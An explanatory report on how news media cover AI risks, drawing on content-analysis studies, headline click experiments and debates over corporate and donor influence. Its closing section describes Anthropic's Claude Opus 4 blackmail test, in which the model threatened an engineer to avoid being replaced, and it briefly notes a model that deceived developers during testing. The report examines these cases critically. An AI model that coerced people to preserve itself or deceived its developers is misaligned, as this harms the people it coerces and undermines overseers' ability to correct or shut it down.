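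*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, Reuters Institute, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting by six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and more sources came from industry than from any other group. The Reuters Institute complained that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that the press portrays AI as the Terminator.

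Chuan and colleagues coded American newspaper articles about AI from 2009 to 2018 and found that business was the main topic of 35%. About 65% of the articles cited someone from a company and 29% cited a scientist. Benefits appeared in 52.9% of articles, slightly more often than risks. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and threats to privacy. Reporters described these fairly concretely but tended to be vague about threats to human existence. The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018.

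These conclusions depend heavily on one newspaper. More than half of the articles that Chuan and colleagues found before sampling came from The New York Times, which was also the largest source of data in several other well-known studies of the period. Tabloid readers may have seen different coverage of AI.

### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI coverage in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The sample contained 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India.

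They used an approach from linguistics in which a "frame" is much smaller than Entman's: it is the scene a word brings to mind, including the roles in it. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker and something to warn about. Software labelled the frames in every sentence, and the researchers selected those about danger and related subjects such as crime, weapons and deception. Unlike a sentiment score, these labels can show whether AI is causing the danger or helping to prevent it.

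The share of articles with at least one danger scene rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Scenes of warning became three times as common relative to the rest. Two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other counted 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI was protecting people or had no clear role. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the danger sentences.

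The number of articles about AI grew much faster than the share that mentioned danger. The sample contains an average of 132 articles a month before ChatGPT's launch and 842 a month after it. Multiplying these averages by the shares gives roughly 50 articles a month that mentioned danger before the launch and 377 after. That is a seven- to eightfold increase, although the share rose by only seven percentage points. If agenda-setting works for AI, this growth may have mattered more than any change of tone.

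The mix of outlets also changed, which weakens the comparison. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the six months before the launch, and the Indian sites had published very little about AI until then. Part of the shift may therefore come from outlets that had just started covering AI, rather than from more fearful coverage at the others. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change.

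Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 into themes. Allaham and colleagues report that Roe and Perkins found no evidence of strong polarisation. Left-leaning and right-leaning papers therefore do not seem to have taken opposite sides on ChatGPT at that stage.

Quality newspapers also wrote critically about AI, though not necessarily to raise an alarm. A reporter can doubt that a product works without spreading fear of superhuman machines. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found the coverage more nuanced and critical than the usual picture of a press that hypes technology. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, found a cautious tone and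 more focus on everyday uses than on speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

### Which dangers the news reports

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), has the most detailed count by type of danger. They searched English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 for 41 terms related to AI, and obtained the text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. A language model classified 32,439 of them as describing some effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarised each harm it found, 47,731 in total, from 16,312 articles. About 38% of the 42,853 articles therefore reported a harm, whether or not it had happened yet.

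Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand to develop categories, and the model sorted the rest. The right-hand column below shows their figures converted into shares of the whole sample. An article can count towards several rows.

| Danger | Share of articles that report a harm | Share of all 42,853 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 7.0% |
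| Privacy | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Stories about jobs and the economy were more than three times as common as stories about existential risk, a category that covers extinction, loss of control and AI systems that work against human interests. The researchers concluded that news media were more concerned with tangible, present risks than with what public figures say about superintelligence.

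The 2.8% figure for existential threats may be too high. The model's published instructions define "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because somebody pasted in part of another category's definition. The model seems to have classified harms by the category's name instead, since it correctly labelled 36 of the 38 that the researchers had marked as existential. But it also put about 12 others in the category by mistake. If its error rate was the same across all the articles, the true share would be closer to 2.2%.

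The choice of articles has the opposite effect. The search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the 42,853 articles probably had little to do with AI. Of the 32,439 that described any effect of AI, 3.6% mentioned existential risk. So roughly two to four in every hundred AI articles mentioned it. A mention may be a single sentence, so fewer articles were mainly about it.

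Regional differences were modest. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles reporting harms in Europe, a similar share in the Middle East, and 6.7% in North America. It was rarest in Africa, where social harms such as job losses and political manipulation received more attention than anywhere else.

### Countries and political leanings

The six-country study mentioned earlier has the same authors (Allaham and colleagues), period and news database as the 27-country study, so the two are not independent checks on each other. It sorted harms into a different set of categories, and 12,385 of its articles, or about 40%, reported a harm. For four of its seven kinds of risk, the table gives the percentage of those articles in each country that mentioned each one.

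| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

Misuse here includes cyberattacks, disinformation and targeted manipulation, which is why its share is much larger than deception's share in the 27-country study. American outlets mentioned misuse least, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The researchers suggest that the legacy of apartheid may explain South Africa's attention to discrimination, but they say they lack the local expertise to be sure.

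The table has no column for existential risk because the six-country study did not count it separately. The study included it under failures and limitations of AI systems, along with complaints such as ChatGPT's guardrails being easy to break. About 20% of US articles that reported harms mentioned something in this category. Treating that figure as the share about extinction would overstate that share several times over.

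Allaham and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to compare right-wing and left-wing American outlets. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% and 24.9%, respectively. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared more often in left-wing outlets, in 36.7% of articles compared with 25.7% in right-wing ones. Only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or about 460, came from right-wing outlets.

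Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but the two sides had different victims in mind. Right-wing outlets reported that chatbots favoured the left, that content filters were biased, and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about police who wrongly arrested a heavily pregnant woman because of a facial recognition error. On misuse, the right worried about governments making AI "woke" and the left about AI promoting far-right conspiracy theories. Articles counted in the same category can therefore be telling audiences about nearly opposite problems.

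In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets also mentioned existential risk more often, in 9.1% of their articles reporting harm, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Outlets that the rating site classed as least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk than those at either political extreme.

An earlier American study, *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning media were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning media, mainly because they were more concerned that AI would magnify social biases. Sentiment toward AI also became more negative after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. According to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023), the articles dated from May 2019 to May 2021, and the outlets included The New York Times and The Washington Post on the liberal side and The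 Wall Street Journal and the New York Post on the conservative side.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The Wall Street Journal is a paywalled business newspaper and is likely to cover a new industry more favourably than free right-wing websites do. The earlier study also ended before ChatGPT existed, so it could not capture conservative complaints that chatbots favour the left. In Britain in 2018, right-leaning outlets likewise stressed investment, automation and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy.

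### Are North American newspapers biased against AI?

Piper and Pearman asked whether some AI coverage is gloomy because of its subject or because the press publishing it is gloomy in general. They compared four North American newspapers (The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail) with eight English-language outlets in China, India and the Middle East, from January 2022 to September 2024. Of their 12,924 articles, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, 1,000 from each region, had turned up in the search but were mainly about something else. These are the most useful part of the design because they show how each region's press writes about other subjects.

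The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to state the moral of every article in one sentence, reduce that moral to a few keywords, and classify the article's tone as positive, neutral or negative. They varied the wording of their instructions in eight ways because phrasing can affect a model's output. People who checked the keywords for 100 articles judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

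North American stories about AI more often had morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while those from the other regions more often had morals about development, prosperity and cooperation. After adjusting for differences between the models and instructions, Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere.

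But North American articles about other subjects were even more negative, at 40.8%, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% in the other regions. By this measure, the North American press covered AI less negatively than other subjects. *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* also found American coverage more negative than coverage elsewhere. It rated 91% of COVID-19 stories in major American media as negative, compared with 54% in major media outside the United States.

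Piper and Pearman then found that morals urging caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions. When they compared articles with the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any one newspaper, so no single newspaper was responsible. They concluded that general negativity accounts for much of the difference, though tone does not explain the small gap that remains.

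The comparison between AI stories and other stories supports this conclusion better than the shrinking gap does. An article that portrays AI badly nearly always has a cautionary moral, so holding tone constant removes much of what the researchers want to explain. Their measure of tone is also a problem, because the instructions in the paper's appendix were for the models to judge how a story portrayed AI. Those instructions are awkward to apply to an article on another subject, and the appendix gives no alternative wording for the 4,000 comparison articles. If the models applied the instructions literally, the 40.8% is a less reliable guide to the general mood of North American news.

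The list of cautionary keywords includes "trust", "fairness", "transparency" and "responsibility", so an article could count as cautionary without being alarming. One example would be an article about a company that publishes its safety tests.

Some of the contrast with other regions may also reflect limits on what journalists there are free to print. One of the two outlets for China is the state-owned China Daily. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a content analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no talk of risk and prominent national pride. The sample includes no European newspapers, so it is hard to tell whether North American coverage is unusually gloomy or resembles coverage in other places with a critical press.

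Even in North America, the tone of coverage depended heavily on the industry. Stories about AI in politics were the most negative, and those about law, media and entertainment also leaned negative. Coverage of healthcare, finance, retail and semiconductors was generally more positive.

### Why the results clash

Studies of headlines from similar years disagree on whether positive or negative ones are more common. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and rated 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on why people hold back from using AI, describes a large study of global news in which negative headlines outnumbered positive ones. In the richer countries of the Global North, about 24% were negative. Most headlines in both samples were neutral. Two of the five main themes in the first sample were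 about stocks, investment and market forecasts, and a rise in a chipmaker's share price reads as good news, so a sample with less financial news would probably look more negative.

The most positive result comes from Carma, a media monitoring company. It examined 12,000 articles that 500 outlets published in 2025 and classed 57% of the coverage as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma's customers have an interest in how the media treat companies, though this does not make the count wrong.

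Carma's 57% is compatible with Allaham and colleagues' finding that 38% of articles report a harm. An article that mostly praises a new product but briefly mentions job losses would count as positive in a study of tone and as reporting a harm in a study of risks.

The studies also differ in how much paywalled news they include. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites, and Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve most of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls. Piper and Pearman used a commercial database, and all their American articles came from three newspapers that charge readers. The studies therefore describe what different groups read, and none covers television or social media.

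The results also depend on whether researchers count headlines or whole articles. A headline has little room for qualifications or a list of possible harms, so most headlines are rated neutral. Full articles often mention risk briefly. Since much of the audience never opens the article, counts based on full text probably overstate how many different dangers people hear about. They could also understate the alarm if editors pick the most frightening line for the headline, as some did with GPT-2. To settle this, researchers would need to score headlines and articles separately, which the larger studies did not do.

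In every period these studies cover, most press coverage of AI was not alarmist. However, Piper and Pearman found that coverage was more negative in North America than in the other regions they examined, and danger became more prominent after ChatGPT's release. None of the samples extends into 2026, so they can't be used to measure how much coverage the extinction warnings of September 2026 received.

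## Why do newsrooms and companies favour stories of danger?

Stories about danger are a minority of AI coverage, but there are far more of them than before ChatGPT. Critics say that newsrooms favour these stories because they need clicks and are short of time and expertise, and that companies may gain from seeming to own something powerful. Researchers have measured how well negative headlines attract readers in thousands of randomised experiments, but the claim that companies profit from frightening people rests mostly on argument. Several of the same pressures also push reporters towards praising AI.

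### Do negative headlines attract more clicks?

The best evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that became very popular in the early 2010s with headlines designed to spread on social media. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They chose the most promising, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks on each.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of Upworthy's headline experiments. These covered about 105,000 headline versions, more than 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. Filtering rules fixed in advance left 12,448 experiments. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard word list and compared headlines tested for the same story, which separated the effect of wording from the appeal of the subject, such as a plane crash. In a headline of average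 length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

The 2.3% is a relative gain. On average, 1.39% of views led to a click, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or from 13,900 clicks per million views to roughly 14,220. No editor would notice the difference on a single story, but a site whose headlines get 100 million views a month would gain about 32,000 clicks. If it tested different versions of every headline and kept the one with the most clicks, it could drift towards negative wording without anyone deciding to. The direct reward is still modest. If each page view earned one cent in advertising, the extra clicks would bring in $320 a month.

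Other features of a headline can affect clicks much more than negative words do. In one test of headlines for a story about children and cartoons, the most successful had a click rate of 1.10% and the least successful 0.66%, although both contained a negative word.

The main result has held up in two checks. Matias (2024), who had helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of the experiments might not have assigned headlines at random. The likely cause was a server that stored one version of a page and showed it to every visitor for a while. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those experiments and got nearly identical results. Their word list was also crude, counting the "kind" in "kind of important" as a positive word. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, instead used two language models to classify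 the headlines by meaning. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer.

The result may not apply to AI news. Robertson and colleagues sorted the stories into topics such as entertainment, parenting and women's rights, none of which was technology. The effect of negative words was strongest for government and the economy, probably the closest match to AI. Upworthy also promoted itself as a source of positive news, and its click rates fell over the years, perhaps because readers grew used to its style. Most importantly, the experiments compared headlines for stories that editors had already decided to run, so they cannot show whether a story about AI helping hackers attracts more readers than one about AI finding tumours.

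The study's researchers predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but found the opposite. When the share of such words in a headline rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between headlines), the odds of a click fell by 0.7%. The same increase for words associated with sadness raised the odds by 0.7%, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Headlines about dangerous AI presumably rely more on fear than on sadness, which makes it hard to use the study to explain alarming coverage of AI. It gives more support to the old newsroom belief that bad news sells than to the idea that frightening news sells.

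Fear may influence sharing more than clicking. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in public, and that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* studied negative tone in general and found that more negative articles were shared more. Since most shares of news links on Facebook come without a click, an alarming headline could reach a large audience but bring its publisher few readers.

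Many scholars are more certain about the role of attention than this evidence justifies. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 researchers in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The researchers thought these stories were polarised between threats and miracle cures, and in almost every case they blamed hype from the media, science fiction writers or technology companies seeking attention they could turn into money. Chubb and colleagues make clear that they studied scholars' beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Most headlines about AI are neutral, which would be hard to explain if the pursuit of clicks determined the tone of AI news.

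### Shortages of time and expertise

Reporters who cover AI complain about the pace of news. Svea Eckert, a German television journalist, has been interviewing colleagues across German newsrooms about what hinders accurate reporting. In *Covering AI* (2026), an interview for the European Science-Media Hub, she said that the speed of the news cycle conflicts with the time it takes to understand the technology, and that this often makes reporting shallower. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that even a day's delay can hurt a story, and that outlets rarely go back to ask whether a product worked.

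Deadlines help explain why reporters repeat what companies tell them, but not why they would prefer the frightening parts. When a famous executive predicts disaster, the prediction is new, quotable and ready to print, whereas checking it might take months. *From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025), a study for the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, draws on interviews with 12 specialists on AI and its effects. One compared such statements to "throwing a big rock into the lake" and added that they were easy to report. But an executive's promise to cure cancer is just as easy to report.

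Fermiano and Goerg also surveyed 90 journalists from 32 countries in 2024 about what prevented in-depth reporting on AI in their regions. The most common answers were a lack of training (53%) and a poor understanding of basic AI concepts (51%), while 34% mentioned difficulty getting data or sources and only 18% said there was too much hype. The sample was small, and the journalists had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The Pulitzer Center commissioned the study partly to guide its programme for training reporters to cover AI, so it had some interest in finding a demand for training.

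Few reporters specialise in AI. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay from early 2025, estimates that about 20 journalists worldwide covered it full-time and roughly 100 part-time. Those figures look low, and they come from staff at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which raises money to place more AI reporters in newsrooms. A shortage is still plausible. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) explains that specialists are expensive, so struggling newsrooms give complex subjects to general reporters, whose work is less critical.

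Inexperienced reporters can be too quick to condemn, as well as "less critical" in the usual sense of being too willing to believe a company's good news. One specialist told Fermiano and Goerg about journalists who phoned knowing they were supposed to be concerned about some new technology, but not why, and wanted a quick explanation of what was bad about it. Melissa Heikkilä, then a senior reporter at MIT Technology Review, complained in *'Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine'* that confusion about what AI can do led to embarrassing mistakes, such as writing about programs as if they were people. Writing about them this way can make an ordinary fault sound like deliberate scheming.

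### Dependence on companies for access

Reporters need companies to answer questions, grant interviews and let them try new models. OpenAI, for example, let a few outlets try GPT-2 before announcing it. This dependence mostly discourages criticism. Karen Hao, the first journalist to profile OpenAI, told Democracy Now! that the company was deeply unhappy with the result and refused to talk to her for three years. In a conversation with Hao for The Nerve, the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr said technology companies "cultivate journalists and drip-feed them information" and expect them to spread the companies' version of events in return. Both women are prominent critics of the industry, and their accounts don't show how common such treatment is, but being shut out for three years makes it harder for a reporter to cover a company.

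Reporters also return to the same few experts. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) drew on Canadian newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021 and interviews with journalists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the research institute Mila, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic of AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". In Britain and the United States, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that AI scholars with ties to industry tended to get many times more news mentions than those without. It found no significant relationship between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them.

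A narrow circle of sources makes coverage depend heavily on what a few people think, though it does not in itself favour danger. Canadian coverage was largely favourable while Bengio and other leading scientists were promoting AI. In March 2023 Bengio, one of the country's most-quoted advocates of AI, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, and he became a source of warnings about AI.

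### The argument that warnings are marketing

Eckert told ESMH that stories of hype or doom often start with the companies themselves. Some critics go further and argue that companies warn about their own products because they benefit from doing so. Yann LeCun made a version of this argument after Anthropic's espionage report, as others had about GPT-2.

The first part of the argument is that warnings of danger bring companies publicity. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, since a program that barely works would pose little threat. Reporters would recognise a boast about the model as advertising, but a company that says its model worries its own staff appears to be speaking against its own interests, so the claim may get front-page coverage for free.

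The same warning could attract investors, who may want a stake in a technology that might overturn whole industries. Five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion in the company, but nothing shows that the warning influenced Microsoft, whose own researchers could judge OpenAI's work. No study seems to have tested whether issuing warnings helps companies raise more money.

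Warnings may also bring regulation that protects established companies. If a law required every developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. His proposal fits this explanation, but someone who sincerely feared those models might also have made it.

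Companies' critics can spread the same message without meaning to. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings. For example, if a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic who warns that the company controls our minds endorses its sales pitch. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel, admitted that its own technology desk often favoured such alarming coverage.

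Dandurand and colleagues argued that, in coverage of the 2023 pause letter, alarm about a distant future overshadowed well-documented harms such as the exploitation of workers, racism and disinformation. They also thought the letter promoted "responsible AI" by contrasting it with an uncontrollable kind, although in the industry the term had mostly meant vague, voluntary principles that nobody could enforce.

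Vinsel's idea of criti-hype explains how exaggerated claims can spread even if the company plans nothing and the critic is sincere. But the label only fits if the company's claim is false or unproven. If a model really can break into a bank's computers, a critic who says so is not spreading hype. Someone therefore has to find out what the technology can do before deciding whether a warning is criti-hype.

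### Replies to the marketing argument

Many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Hawking, the most-cited critic in the Canadian study, was a physicist. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists Canadian reporters had quoted most often as an authority on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Backing for the pause letter was more mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risks, organised it, but Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated an AI company. Academics and campaigners can also gain influence or grants by raising an alarm. Independent critics are evidence that companies did not invent these worries, but not that a company is sincere when it repeats them.

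Stories of danger can also hurt a company's business. A company that says hackers have used its product gives cautious customers a reason to wait and politicians a reason to call for regulation, as Senator Murphy did after Anthropic announced that its AI had been used for espionage.

Companies often do not welcome regulation when it comes, which counts against the theory that they issued warnings to get it. In 2025 Altman told the Senate that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of state rules, and soon afterwards members of Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Hao told Democracy Now! (2025) that the timing was "not a coincidence", but acknowledged that she had not reported on how the proposal came about. Supporters of the marketing argument could answer that a large company might welcome a single national law that it helped to write, but no other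 regulation. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because supporters can explain a company's requests for rules as protection from competitors and its opposition to them as protection of its profits.

OpenAI's behaviour towards the press is another reason to doubt the marketing argument. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI and its allies had been trying to "brighten the dark portrait of their industry" in the media. A company that thought fear was good for sales would have little reason to do this. But the article that prompted Tani's report was about OpenAI's legal threats against its critics. A company could object to stories about its conduct and still welcome stories about the frightening power of its models, so this evidence counts against only the crudest form of the argument.

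Publishers also have financial reasons to favour AI companies. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has signed agreements to use material from publishers including News Corp, Vox Media, The Atlantic, Time and the Financial Times. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis calls such agreements "pure lobbying". Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, was more relaxed about his company's arrangement with OpenAI in the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026: "If that payment feels like it’s a fair transaction price, you say yes." Several of Fermiano and Goerg's interviewees also believed that most media outlets had sponsorship ties with large technology companies.

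AI companies also give grants to newsrooms. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, had started a $10 million AI programme for big-city newspapers with backing from OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had already announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which has funded 13 non-profit newsrooms to experiment with AI. This money pays for tools, not for articles about OpenAI, but it could still make a publisher reluctant to offend the funders. The Pulitzer Center has noted that technology companies often concentrated earlier grants and training in places where regulators put the most pressure on them. None of this proves that a payment changed a story, but an editor who wanted to please these funders would not necessarily choose to frighten readers about AI.

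### Who pays for reporting on AI risks?

The fiercest argument about money concerns the Tarbell Center, which began in 2022. Its fellowship gives early-career journalists training, a $50,000 stipend and nine months in a newsroom. Fellows have worked at outlets including Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists its funders, which include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Both funders worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

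In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against non-profit groups that had criticised it. Tani revealed that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC because the reporter was a Tarbell fellow. The Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders, was among the groups mentioned in the story. NBC had not told its readers about this connection, and it quietly added a disclosure.

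Critics of the fellowship say that newsrooms are accepting free labour from donors with an ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that NBC announced major layoffs a month after taking on its fellow, and the fellowship had grown from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Some also see a commercial interest, because Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

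Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre keeps its funding strictly separate from its fellows' work and never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell dismissed the complaint as OpenAI "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

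Tani thought the fellows had produced some scoops, including stories that were positive about AI and others that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, at a time when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor, his employer, had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

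Donors can influence the news without dictating what it says, by paying for more reporters on a subject they consider important and helping to choose who those reporters are. *The Case for Journalism on AI* is fairly open about this. Its author, a Tarbell employee writing in a personal capacity, argued that journalism could help to steer the development of AI, and complained that many outlets dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing. The essay also said that journalism might not suit people who wanted only to promote a conclusion. When a commenter objected that scepticism about rapid progress was a valid position for a reporter, the author called this "really fair pushback" and agreed that the marketing charge had some basis.

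If there really were only about 20 full-time AI journalists in the world, 16 fellows would be a large addition. That supports Tarbell's claim that the subject needed more reporters, and also the critics' claim that a few donors could noticeably influence it. Stipends for 16 people come to only $800,000, though, much less than either of the newsroom programmes that OpenAI has backed. Readers have good reason to want both kinds of funding disclosed, but the two are not equivalent, since Tarbell pays people who write about AI companies and OpenAI's grants mostly pay for software and the staff to run it.

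Researchers could test the accusation of bias by comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desks, and checking whether the fellows write more about extinction, quote different experts or make more mistakes. Nobody seems to have done this, so both sides are arguing about what effect the money might have.

### A reason to exaggerate is not proof

The NBC story shows that a report's funding cannot settle whether it is accurate. An organisation whose funder appeared in the story paid the reporter's salary, which is a conflict of interest. But according to Tani, OpenAI complained about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. Readers deserved to know about the connection, but it does not change the fact that the legal threats were made.

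A company's motive to exaggerate can also mislead critics. OpenAI had an incentive to exaggerate the danger of GPT-2, but a critic who started from that motive would have looked for exaggeration in the announcement and missed it in the headlines.

Companies can also have reasons to understate a danger, especially when they want to release a model soon. If a motive were enough to discredit a statement, nobody could believe an AI company whether it called its model dangerous or safe. A motive is a good reason to check the statement and ask for evidence from people outside the company.

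Proving that a company exaggerated means comparing what it said with what it knew or what was true. Internal messages might show that its staff did not believe their own warning. A technical report might contain weaker results than the blog post that announced it. Researchers have looked for the same kind of gap in press releases about medical studies. Independent testers might also find that the model cannot do what the company fears. When critics in 2026 accused Anthropic of using Claude Mythos Preview for marketing, the most useful evidence came from tests of what the model could do.

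## What is lost when a safety test becomes a headline?

Tests of what a model can do are good evidence, but they also lead to many alarming headlines. Dangerous behaviour is rare in ordinary use, so testers build situations meant to provoke it. They may invent a company or a computer network, give the model instructions that raise the stakes, and switch off the filters that would normally block such behaviour. They repeat each test because the same model can respond differently each time. These are sensible ways to find problems before customers encounter them, but the results mean little without the test conditions, which rarely fit in a headline.

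Readers who see only the headline may think that something researchers arranged happened by itself. They may also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026 a model under test at a British government institute tried to deceive software developers, and anyone who dismissed the story as only a test would have missed its most important fact, that the developers were real.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and advertised its skill at coding and reasoning. The company also published a system card, a developer's technical report on a new model's abilities and risks. The card is 120 pages long, and its account of blackmail takes up three short paragraphs.

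Anthropic's testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system. Others implied that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers told the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long run. According to Anthropic, the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" in this situation, threatening to expose the affair unless the company keeps it running.

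Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of rollouts (complete runs of the scenario) even when the emails said its replacement shared its values and was more capable. This is the well-known figure, but the model attempted blackmail more often when the replacement did not seem to share its values.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

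The passage does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how precise the 84% is. Chance alone could move the figure by about ten percentage points either way if there were 50 runs, or by about two if there were 1,000. More runs would not make the scenario more typical, though, because they would all follow much the same script.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic described extreme acts of self-preservation as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. This is compatible with the 84% figure, which is how often the model attempted blackmail in a situation the testers had built to leave it few other options. "Rare" describes its behaviour across everything they tried. Anthropic concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

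### What the headlines kept

The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* presents one contrived scenario as a general rule. It suggests that telling the system it will be removed is enough to prompt a threat, but the model also had to have a secret to exploit and no better way to object. The article itself was careful to mention the fictional company, the instruction about goals and the lack of other options. It also included the phrase "rare and difficult to elicit" and Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk.

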